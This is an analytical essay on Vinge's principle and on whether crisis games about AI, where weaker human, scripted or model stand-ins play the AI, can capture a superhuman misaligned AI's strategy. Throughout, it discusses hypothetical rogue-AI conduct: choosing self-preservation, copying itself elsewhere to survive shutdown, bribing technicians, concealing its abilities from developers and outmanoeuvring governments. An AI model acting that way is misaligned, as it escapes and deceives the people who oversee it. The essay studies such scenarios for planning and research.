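# Why a weaker player cannot reproduce a smarter adversary's strategy, and what this means for crisis games about superhuman AI

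## How crisis games represent an AI, and where the argument comes from

A crisis game is an exercise in which people play decision-makers in a fictional emergency and decide, turn by turn, what to do. Political and military planners have used such games since the Cold War. More recently, researchers have applied them to loss of control over artificial intelligence. In these scenarios, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is acting in the world, and the people responsible for it cannot easily stop it.

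In a crisis game about AI, someone or something has to choose the AI's actions. The AI is often superhuman, meaning better than the best humans at strategy, hacking, persuasion and whatever other skills matter in the crisis, and no participant is that good. An argument known as Vinge's principle makes this problem precise, and the games' designers and players disagree about how much it should worry them.

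### What happens in a crisis game

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) defines a wargame as any reality-based decision-making game with human players, from a small seminar to an event that lasts days and involves many teams. The subject can be a war, a disaster or a failing piece of technology. Some of these games are rigid, meaning that players choose from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine what follows. In open games, players describe in words what they would do, and anything possible in real life is allowed. Most tabletop exercises, where the players sit around a table and talk, are open. An open game is therefore a rich domain, meaning one too complex for anyone to know the best play or even list all the options.

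Open play needs a person, rule or program, called the adjudicator, to decide whether an action succeeds. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, describes players stating their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators proposing outcomes. If the player acting as President orders the country's data centres unplugged, the adjudicator decides how many shut down, how fast, and whether the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. The adjudicator also reconciles conflicting plans and introduces events that no player ordered, such as a riot.

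The players are usually people who might hold the real jobs, or who study them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which 10 to 16 participants spent two hours on a crisis. They played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and included serving officials and former deputy secretaries. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people, in which one man played the entire AI safety community and others played roles such as President and Chief of Staff. In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, players represent rival states and AI companies.

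Some games aim to train their players, and others to study how a situation might unfold. A poor imitation of an AI might still give an official useful practice, even if an analyst learns nothing from it about how such a crisis would end.

Analysts use games to study this subject because there is so little history to learn from. Smith and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) had not yet appeared and had no agreed definition. They think games suit this situation because researchers can use them to explore a policy problem before anyone knows which factors matter or how they connect. They also expect US policy on advanced AI to be shaped mostly by crises and incidents, which makes rehearsal useful in itself.

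*The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) describes a "hacking spree" by AI agents in 2026, but breaking into a computer system is far from outmanoeuvring a government, and there is no past case of an AI doing that. AI companies have begun their own rehearsals. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on the industry's worst-case preparations, and *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware) listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies reportedly running scenarios of a runaway AI.

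### Four ways to choose the AI's actions

The AI player is whoever or whatever chooses the AI's actions. It can be a person, a script, dice or a language model.

A person can play the AI, as Adler did in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI development. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the fictional AI grew more capable. Adler's own abilities did not change, and he admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would have been.

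Designers can script the AI's actions before the game begins. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water systems that leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. One game week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out and have begun taking control of factories. The script includes both steps, so the AI moves on to the factories whatever the players recommend after the attack.

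A game can use dice or another random draw to decide what the AI does. In HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise that Hogan and Brennen use as a test case, participants draw an AI incident at random, then a series of further complications, and respond to each in turn. In Adler's game, a dice roll at the start settled only what the AI valued. Adler, who played the AI, had to choose self-preservation when it conflicted with the good of humanity, but he decided the AI's moves himself.

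Hogan and Brennen also built a program, Snow Globe, in which a language model can play any role, including the adjudicator. When they ran HAIWIRE on it, they had the model play the human responders rather than the misbehaving AI, though nothing in the design prevents it from playing the AI.

All four stand-ins are less capable than the AI they represent. This is obvious for a person. A script contains only what its writers thought of, and a die roll can only produce outcomes that somebody wrote down. A present-day language model is also less capable if the scenario is about an AI well beyond today's.

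### The story that Campbell turned down

The argument that a stand-in must lose something began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!" by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics and computer science. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been surgically raised to a roughly human level and who has a wireless link to an enormous database. Vinge thought the important story was the natural sequel, in which a human would get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. He did once try something similar, which *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected. Vinge recalled, in a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, that Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

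Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that they could also be senile, a possibility Campbell had never mentioned. He explained in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in the magazine Lightspeed, that he invented the "zones of thought" in his own novels to get around the limit. The zones include regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible, an assumption he called magical. He also praised Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* for following such a future as far as the 2070s, by which point, by Vinge's account, Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what it would be like.

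Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, later restated the lesson as a rule for fiction. A character cannot be significantly smarter than its author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would really think.

Yudkowsky has catalogued some of the ways a writer can cheat when portraying a character smarter than the writer. The writer can plant the solution to a later problem in an early chapter, choose only puzzles the character can solve, or make a brilliant-sounding plan work, though many such plans fail in real life. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so superhuman speed is easier to depict than superhuman thought.

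The designer of a crisis game can use the same tricks, by giving the AI player hidden resources, choosing a crisis that suits it, giving it more time to plan than its opponents, or having the adjudicator rule generously. Yudkowsky thinks these tricks have limits. In his view, an author can sometimes portray more intelligence than the work put in would suggest, but still has to put in some work.

### From a rule for writers to a claim about agents

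Vinge drew a much broader conclusion than a rule for novelists. He told Lightspeed that he had argued at a 1982 conference that whatever came after superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. He gave the example that Mark Twain, if a time machine brought him to this century, would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could explain the present to a goldfish.

Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim about an agent's moves, which still allows a good deal about the outcome to be predicted. He already gives the chess version in the August 2006 draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) of a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He argues that he cannot predict exactly where a stronger player will move, because if he could, he would have to be at least that strong himself.

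In 2008 he developed the idea in a series of blog essays. One of them, *Expected Creative Surprises*, which the reading-group post *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* dates to 24 October, distinguishes an intelligent opponent's surprising moves from random ones. A surprising move from a much stronger player is a reason to expect defeat, but a move chosen by dice in a crisis game gives players no reason to expect the AI to win, even if it surprises everyone at the table.

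In a companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to call Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a better player than some lesser grandmaster if he would make the same guess about either player's next move. He answers that he assigns more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict any of the turns, but he knows where the car will stop because he knows what the friend wants and trusts the friend to plan and to know the roads.

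The idea got its present name, Vinge's principle, on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky wrote for in the mid-2010s. A companion entry, *Deep Blue*, is dated December 2015 (Yudkowsky, 2015). Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one when perfect play is out of reach. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. No weaker player could predict the program's moves, because a player who could do so would be able to play as well by copying them. The condition about perfect play excludes games like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best reply to every move and greater ability gives no further advantage.

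Arbital calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a stronger agent's next move while being confident that it will reach its goal. Yampolskiy (2019) has since offered a formal proof that people cannot predict the actions of a smarter-than-human AI both precisely and consistently. An occasional correct guess is therefore not a counterexample.

"More capable" admits of degrees, and chess has a number for them. A player's Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a win counting 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

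expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead raises the stronger player's to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about Kasparov rather well, since the formula predicts results without predicting moves. But ratings are calculated from games with known results, and nobody has such a record for a rogue AI against the National Security Council, so the designers of a crisis game have to assume the skill gap.

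One player's account, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, illustrates how much can rest on that assumption. The AI in that game went conspicuously rogue, and the players had its servers unplugged around the world. They still lost. The shutdown had taken a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through social engineering, hacking or something they would never think of. This is a nearly pure case of Vingean uncertainty, in which people are fairly confident of the outcome but cannot predict the moves that lead to it. The players may well be right, but their verdict seems to owe more to what they already believed about superintelligence than to any winning move they saw in the game. This raises the question of what a game can still show when the AI player is weaker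 than the AI it represents.

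## Why predicting a stronger player's every move would mean playing as well

Vinge's principle has a short proof by imitation. Suppose a chess amateur could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. In a game against Kasparov, she could play the predicted move on every turn. The positions would be the same as if Deep Blue were playing, so she would get the same result. She could do this against any opponent, so over many games her average score would equal Deep Blue's.

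Her real average is far lower, so there is at least one position in which she cannot name Deep Blue's move. In at least one such position, her own choice must also be worse than Deep Blue's, because otherwise she would still score as well as the program.

The proof doesn't show how many such positions there are. When Kasparov captures a piece and Deep Blue has only one sensible way to recapture, much of the audience can predict the next move. An amateur might choose the same move as Deep Blue 39 times out of 40 and still lose the game because of the one move that differed.

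Arbital applies the proof to programmers. Once they write a chess program that plays better than they do, they can no longer predict its exact moves, at least without a machine to help them. They can still understand the program, though. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they knew how it compared moves because they had written the comparison.

Predicting a player's every move means playing as well only if anyone who can name a move can also make it. This assumption is easy to miss in chess because it holds there. It fails in tennis, where a spectator who knew exactly where a champion would place every serve still could not serve like that. An open crisis game is closer to chess, since the AI player only has to describe an action and the adjudicator decides whether it works. But the description has to be exact. "The AI persuades the general" states only an aim, and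 to predict the move, a player has to work out what the AI would say to the general.

### Forecasting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers were unsure of its next move but fairly sure of the game's result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, and its article of that name uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how someone can be fairly sure of the result without knowing the moves that lead to it.

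Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a forecaster writes down a probability for every legal move. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. This is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who knows nothing about chess can give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance and is guaranteed to be calibrated. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster gives Deep Blue a 60% chance of retreating its bishop and a 2% chance of giving up its queen, RandomBlue makes those moves 60% and 2% of the time.

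On any single turn, the forecaster therefore expects the same of both players. But if the forecaster had to play them, they would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. According to Arbital, this is because no human forecaster can work out where all the possible sequences of moves lead. With unlimited time to think, the forecaster could trace every line of play to its end, and their beliefs about the result would follow from their beliefs about the moves. Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, which in practice gives the forecaster a separate reason to expect it to win.

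A surprising move also means something different depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the bishop retreat that the forecaster thought most likely. The sacrifice is therefore probably much better than it looks, and the forecaster should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, it has randomly picked a move with a 2% chance, so the forecaster can take the queen and expect to win sooner. Similarly, if Deep Blue leaves an undefended pawn alone, the pawn may well be bait, but RandomBlue might leave the same pawn alone for no reason.

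How well RandomBlue plays depends on who supplies the forecasts. The forecaster who gives every move 5% makes it move at random. A grandmaster's forecasts would probably make it play respectable chess with an occasional serious blunder. If the forecaster could put 100% on Deep Blue's move every time, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue, as in the proof by imitation.

Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between moves and results when he compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. He would guess both men's moves in the same way, so his belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probabilities he gives to a Kasparov win, a draw and a Mr. G win. A match could refute this prediction. If Kasparov's Elo rating were 200 points higher than Mr. G's, for instance, the Elo formula would give Kasparov an expected score of 0.76 per game, or 7.6 points over ten games.

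Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence*, the essay that contains this comparison, were unimpressed. One pointed out that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader answered that the odds of a bounce to the left or right at each bumper are enough to work out that the ball reaches the bottom, whereas predicting Kasparov's win also requires knowing that he is trying to win. The odds of each of his moves are not enough, because RandomBlue could have the same odds and lose.

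A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to the weather. This comparison seems right, and it mostly explains how we can predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. The temperature forecast depends on the heating being powerful enough for the coldest night, just as the chess forecast depends on Kasparov being good enough to beat his opponent, which in his case we know from his record.

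Vingean uncertainty still allows other kinds of prediction. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. The finder could infer that its builders were very intelligent and that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. So we can sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. An AI player in a crisis game can reasonably assume that a rogue AI would want more computing power, whatever else it wants, without knowing how the rogue AI would get it.

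### What a good but imperfect copy is worth

Nobody who runs a crisis game expects the AI player to match a superhuman AI move for move, so it matters how much a partial match is worth. Suppose that a player matches 90% of a stronger player's moves, that each match is independent of the others, and that the game lasts 40 moves. The chance of reproducing the whole game is then

0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. A player who matched 99% would reproduce the game 67% of the time, and an even chance requires a match of about 98.3%.

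The 90% is assumed for the arithmetic, not measured from chess players, and the calculation can mislead in both directions. A weaker player only needs to score as well as the stronger one, not reproduce the game. On average only four of the 40 moves would differ, and some of those differences would be harmless. But the moves anyone can match are mostly the easy ones. If the four misses fall in the hardest positions, where mistakes do the most damage, matching 90% of the moves could help very little.

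The first miss also puts the weaker player in a position that the stronger player would never have reached. Computer scientists have studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program trains on records of an expert's choices and then acts alone. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound and that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

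Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as a bound. Let the task have T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let e be the learner's chance of choosing differently from the expert in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + e × T²

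One factor of T comes from the chance of a mistake, and the other from the loss that can follow it. The learner has T opportunities to make a mistake, each with probability e, so its chance of making at least one is at most eT. After a mistake, it may face situations that the records don't cover because the expert never got into them. For example, a program that learned to steer from a good driver has rarely seen how to get back from the edge of the road. In the worst case, the learner incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying eT by T gives eT².

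Over 40 steps with a 1% error rate, the bound is 16 out of a possible 40. If mistakes did not compound, it would be 0.4. With a 10% error rate, the bound is 160, which is four times the maximum and therefore uninformative. For a 40-step task, the bound is informative only if the error rate is below 2.5%.

This is an upper limit on the loss, and some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, so a wrong answer tends to make the next one wrong too. By the formula they quote, a 1% error rate leads to about 6.4 mistakes in 40 steps, sixteen times as many as without compounding. But on many tasks the loss is smaller. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the loss need only grow in proportion to T, provided that the learner has practised in the situations its own mistakes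 lead to. Ross and colleagues provide this practice by letting the learner act and then asking the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up. They tried the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

Some mistakes in a crisis are harder to recover from than others. A rogue AI that sends a clumsy phishing email can send another one, but if its developers discover it before it has copied itself anywhere, it may not get a second chance. Someone playing the AI in a crisis game also has no superhuman AI to ask for help.

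In chess, unlike the tasks in the bound, only the final result counts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general version, in which the loss is at most roughly the error rate times the number of steps times the maximum value of the whole task. A chess game is worth one point, so a 1% error rate over 40 moves means a loss of at most about 0.4 of a point.

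Foster and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable training method, the loss need not grow with the length of the task. They assume that the total payoff has a fixed range and that the learner can represent the expert's strategy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, copies of the expert did no worse when the task got longer.

A weaker player copying a stronger one would seem to fail their second condition. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine learners that cannot represent the expert, such as a small language model trained to imitate a more powerful one. They prove that the usual training method, which scores the learner one step at a time, can then multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the task. Another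 method avoids this growth in principle but requires an impractical amount of computation. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments with simulated bodies. Plain copying got markedly worse over longer tasks, apparently because the learner could not represent the expert and not because it had too little data.

According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a learner's errors compound more mildly when it picks from separate options, as in chess, than when it makes continuous adjustments, as in steering. In continuous tasks, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

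All these learners train on records of the expert. The AI player in a crisis game has no such records, so the theorems apply only by analogy. They make it plausible that small shortfalls add up over a long game, especially when the copy is much weaker than the original, but they don't quantify the effect in a two-hour exercise. The AI player might have only four turns, and a player who matches each move 90% of the time would match all four 66% of the time. But a turn in Adler's game represented a few months, during which a real AI would make an enormous number of decisions, so it is hard to say what matching 90% of such a turn would mean.

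### Cases that seem to escape the argument

The clearest exception is a game that people can play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that even this game becomes a rich domain when it is played in the real world, against a person one could bribe or distract. The same entry describes a problem with one good solution among a vast number of equally useless ones, and no clue to where it is. Greater intelligence may not help there either. A crisis could well contain parts of both kinds, such as a computer whose only power cable has already been cut.

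A reader of Arbital raised a subtler objection. Deep Blue is a program, so a patient person could work through its calculations with pencil and paper and predict every move. This is true, but that person could also play those moves, and so would play as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly. The link between predicting and playing therefore holds, but "less capable" has to mean less capable within a given time and with given tools. The reader similarly concluded that the principle applies to such programs only under time limits. The limits are severe in practice. If a program examined a million positions per second and a person needed a minute for each, the person would need nearly two years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's work. Nobody can do this for an AI that hasn't been built yet, because there is no program to work through.

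Recognising a good move is often easier than finding it. When a game is published, chess players can admire a sacrifice they would never have thought of. This does not refute the proof, which is about naming the move beforehand. A chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so anyone who could reliably recognise the best one could find it by checking each in turn. Amateurs cannot do this, so their recognition must depend on help, such as seeing how the game continued.

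The ability to recognize a good plan helps more in an open game, where nobody can list the options. An adjudicator might see at once that a plan would work even if nobody at the table could have invented it. But somebody still has to propose the plan, and some plans would look wrong even then. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who sees the blueprint of a modern air conditioner but, without knowing the physics, cannot tell that it would cool a room.

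A weak player can also play brilliantly by copying somebody else. An amateur who gets her moves from a strong chess program through an earpiece may beat grandmasters without predicting anything, because the program supplies the strength. The proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that anyone who could predict a stronger player's every move could play as well, not that anyone who plays that well must be able to predict those moves. Even with the program's help, the amateur could not predict all of Deep Blue's moves, because equally strong players often choose different moves. In a crisis game, the person playing the AI could get around the limit this way only if a superhuman AI were available to supply the moves.

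Sometimes several moves are equally good, and failing to predict which one a player will choose doesn't make the predictor a weaker player. If Deep Blue tossed a coin to choose between two winning moves, even a far stronger player could not predict its choice. Arbital sets exact ties aside as unlikely in a program that calculates deeply and scores positions to many decimal places. They may be more common outside chess. If an AI wants to get into a building with five unlocked doors, a person playing the AI in a crisis game can pick a different door than it would and still get it inside. The proof therefore has to count only wrong predictions that would lead to a worse result. An unexpected move is not by itself a sign of a better player, since a weaker one can also surprise people by considering options they never consider.

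In poker, even equals cannot predict each other, because a player whose bluffs were predictable would lose money. In the simpler game of rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. A beginner who does this will break even in the long run against the best player in the world. So a player can do as well as an opponent without being able to predict the opponent's moves. The proof by imitation still works if the imitator knows the odds of each move instead of the move itself. Someone who knew exactly how often a strong poker player bluffs in each situation could bluff equally often and do as well on average. These odds are part of the poker player's strategy, whereas RandomBlue plays very badly because its odds only reflect the forecaster's ignorance of a move that Deep Blue chooses for a reason.

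Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) report a more general result in *Impossibility Results in AI*. When players are unsure what their opponents want, it can be impossible to predict what perfectly rational players will do, because each player's decisions influence the opponent's behaviour, which then affects the player's own decisions. Further assumptions can make their behaviour predictable. In a crisis, the officials and the AI may well be unsure of each other's aims, and would then find each other hard to predict even if they were equally capable.

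### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the imitation argument to AI in general and presents it as a theorem, meant to hold even if we know the AI's final goals. His proof supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

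This is the argument about Deep Blue with a superintelligence in place of the chess program, and it depends on the same assumptions. One is that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, which the tennis example calls into question. Another is that making the same decisions is enough to be equally smart, however long the person takes and whatever tools they use. The proof also depends on what "superintelligence" means. If it means an agent that makes better decisions than any person can, the conclusion follows almost immediately, but if it means something else, such as an agent that thinks faster, the proof needs another step.

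Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about Yampolskiy's own proof in their survey of impossibility results. They mark the proof as less than rigorous, query the definition of "superhuman", and say that the proof relies on an unstated definition. They add that it does not exclude predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. A crisis game depends on the answer, which the proof does not provide. The proof shows only that a person must mispredict at least one of the superintelligence's decisions.

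Yampolskiy allows that people can still make statistical forecasts that beat chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise should be proportional to the difference in intelligence, but he offers no measurements to support this. He also collects other writers' suggestions about what would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to behave in some respects like the rational agents of economic theory. Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. An adjudicator can safely refuse a move that requires turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, since no agent, however smart, should be able to do that (an example Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital).

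### From unpredictable moves to a mild ending

People who apply the argument to crisis games can easily slide between three claims:

1. A weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's exact moves.
2. A weaker player cannot play as well as a stronger one.
3. A crisis game with a weaker AI player ends too mildly, meaning that the people in it come off better than they would against the real AI.

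The proof by imitation shows that a weaker player cannot predict every exact move a stronger player makes, though the predictions may fail in only a few positions. The proof applies only when the domain is rich and the weaker player has neither unlimited time nor a stronger helper.

A weaker player cannot play as well as a stronger one, because "weaker" means getting worse results on average. The proof starts from this premise. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent still has an expected score of about 0.09 per game and will sometimes draw or win. One good performance by an AI player in a single game is therefore compatible with the argument.

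The claim that the game ends too mildly is about the whole exercise, including the human players and the adjudicator, and it does not follow from either of the other claims. It is true only if the moves the AI player missed would have changed the ending. A mediocre player may win if the scenario gives the AI control of most of the world's computers on the first turn. If the AI is on one machine in a locked room, with no network and nobody to talk to, even a brilliant player may lose.

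The claim also requires that people suffer more when the AI plays better. This need not hold at every step, though it is natural to assume about a misaligned AI. A person playing the AI who wants to copy it onto more computers may start a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, because they can't think of anything subtler. A more capable AI might quietly rent the computers. In that case, the weaker player's game does more harm to people, at least up to that point.

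Finally, the other players and the adjudicator have to behave realistically, or at least not make errors that offset the AI player's weakness. The officials' roles also go to stand-ins, who may have two hours and no staff where the real officials would have days and whole departments. If the stand-ins play worse than those officials would, the AI player's weakness may not show in the result. An adjudicator who believes a superhuman AI could persuade anyone may also let a clumsy lie succeed, and the AI then wins with a move that would have failed in real life.

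## The view that the games understate a superhuman AI

Steven Adler, who played the AI in the 2025 exercise, expected it to become smarter than "plain old Steven Adler" fairly quickly. If it did, he was a passable substitute in the first round but became a worse one with every half hour of play, and he was least fit to play the AI in the last rounds, which decided how the story ended.

It takes a further argument to show that the people playing against the AI would have done worse against a real superhuman one. The usual argument treats the AI player's result as a lower bound on the real AI's result.

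### The lower-bound argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The real AI could carry out any plan that its stand-in thought of.
2. It could also think of plans that the stand-in missed.
3. It would choose whichever plan served its goals best.

If the person playing the AI gets a copy of it out of the building by bribing a technician, the real AI could also bribe the technician, or use a better plan if it had one, so it does at least as well as the player.

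In symbols, let S be the set of plans the stand-in can think of, A the set the real AI can think of, and v(p) how well a plan p would serve the AI's goals. The first premise makes S a part of A, so

best v in A ≥ best v in S ≥ v(the plan the stand-in chose)

The second step is also an inequality because the stand-in may overlook the best plan in S. The bound doesn't need the second premise, which only gives a reason to expect the real AI to do strictly better than the stand-in. The third premise is slightly too strong, because even a very capable AI has to choose by its estimate of v, which can be wrong. The bound is therefore safer as a claim about averages than about any single crisis.

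Arbital supports the first premise for an AI that is "efficient" relative to human civilisation, which roughly means that it never makes a mistake people can predict. Such an AI could use at least any tactic a human can think of. An AI could beat every human hacker and still not be efficient in this sense, because if it understood people badly, it might never think of the bribe. One reader of the Arbital entry complained that the entry switches between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The first premise can fail for an AI of the second kind.

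A lower bound also doesn't show how far above it the true value lies. Arbital's entry suggests that the distance could be enormous. It gives the example of people in the 10th century trying to set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th, and it suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. These are conjectures, and someone could accept the lower-bound argument while rejecting all of them.

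If this argument is right, a win for the AI player is much more informative than a loss. If Adler's AI takes over, a better player in the same position should manage it too, but if the humans stop it, they have learned only that they can stop Adler. The war-gaming specialist Downes-Martin reached a similar conclusion about military games in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009). In his view, a game can provide evidence against a plan but never for one, because it follows a single path through an enormous space of possible decisions.

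### What the argument takes for granted

The inequality compares two players who have the same goal and resources, face the same adjudicator, and get the same responses from their opponents. A crisis game can break any of these conditions.

The AI's goals are the easiest part to get wrong. The values of Adler's AI were set by rolling dice, and a real AI may have different ones. The person playing the AI also has their own goals. Downes-Martin warns that players try to win, or to please their bosses and colleagues, even when this conflicts with the purpose of the game. A player who wants an exciting game may try to seize the world's power grids when the AI would have settled for a few rented servers, and the game would then give a bound on the wrong quantity.

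Resources and adjudication matter because a real AI can only copy plans that would work in reality. If the scenario gives the AI player a thousand hacked data centres and a real AI in the same crisis would have one, the real AI may be unable to carry out the player's best plan. The same is true if the plan depends on a bribe that the adjudicator allows but any real technician would report.

The assumption about opponents' responses seems to merit the most doubt, because it can fail even in a well-run game. It requires v(p) to be the same whoever attempts the plan, but people respond both to what an opponent does and to what they think it could do. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, saw this problem in deterrence. In a passage reproduced in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, he considers whether too great a capacity for surprise attack might provoke the enemy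 to strike first, for fear of being disarmed. Similarly, officials who believe that an AI could outwit them within a week may cut its power within the hour, although they would have let an AI of Adler's ability run for the whole week.

Having more options can therefore leave a player worse off. An article from the Belfer Center illustrates Schelling's idea with a general who burns the bridges behind his army. This leaves him fewer options, but his troops will fight harder and the enemy may hesitate to attack.

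People who hold the view can reply that a superhuman AI would hide its abilities, so others would respond to it as they would to a weaker one. Arbital lists concealment among the things an AI might attempt once it understood its programmers well enough. This reply works well for scenarios in which nobody yet knows what the AI can do, but less well when the developers have tested the model for months or the scenario begins with a briefing that describes the AI as superhuman.

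### Rehearsing for the attacks somebody thought of

A game that understates the AI may also be harmful as training. Officials who play it several times get better at stopping the attacks that the AI player came up with, but they may leave more confident without being any better prepared for attacks the player didn't think of.

Human opponents can already cause this kind of surprise. The Washingtonian describes an American war game in which the home side, Blue, spent months studying the enemy side, Red, and believed it had accounted for every possible move. On the first day, Red's commander sent his attack orders by motorcycle courier, calls shouted from minarets and Second World War-style signal lights, none of which Blue had considered.

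Schelling explained why no amount of study would have completed Blue's list. In a 1987 essay on war games, quoted by Conversable Economist, he offered what he called an impossibility theorem, that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous his analysis or heroic his imagination.

Schelling meant this as a reason to play games, though people sometimes quote it as a warning about them. He had been defending crisis games since at least 1964, when, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), he and two colleagues argued over their merits in drafts that circulated inside RAND. By 1987 he thought that most of a game's benefits, such as motivating the players, gave no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights. The exception was that a game can confront a player with something that would never have occurred to them,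 because the opponent thinks of different possibilities.

That remedy works well when the real adversary is also human. For a superhuman one, it helps only with attacks that some human at the table might think of. Suppose that each of a dozen players independently has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular attack. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

If each player's chance is 0.1%, the group's chance drops to about 1.2%, and if the attack depends on something no human knows, it is zero however many people play. These percentages are invented, and treating the players' chances as independent overstates the group's chance, since security officials tend to miss the same things.

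Players on the enemy side can also carry over their own habits. In an interview in the WGBH archive, a participant in American crisis games of the early 1960s recalled how hard it was to start a nuclear war in them. The control team fed both sides misinformation to provoke them, but this rarely worked. The participant thought this was because senior American officials were cautious, even in play, and attributed very similar behaviour to the Soviets. Their caution may have made the games too mild. The participant also hoped the games showed that real escalation was difficult, and they may have been fairly accurate, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange.

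Players' skill is a separate problem from their temperament. Downes-Martin argues that a game that tests a new concept can show either how experts would use the concept or how novices would "flail around" with it. The newer the concept, the fewer experts there are, and novices often don't realise they are novices. In one game he mentions, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more concepts that had only just been invented. Everyone who plays a superhuman AI is a novice in that role, though Adler was aware of this.

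Military games partly address this by briefing the enemy side thoroughly. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* is by someone who led the enemy side in nine of twelve wargames over five years, with help from teams of intelligence experts. It argues that the friendly side, Blue, learns nothing without an effective opponent. Intelligence agencies have files on foreign navies, but the closest equivalent for an AI well beyond today's is the record of weaker models.

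### The AI-box role-plays

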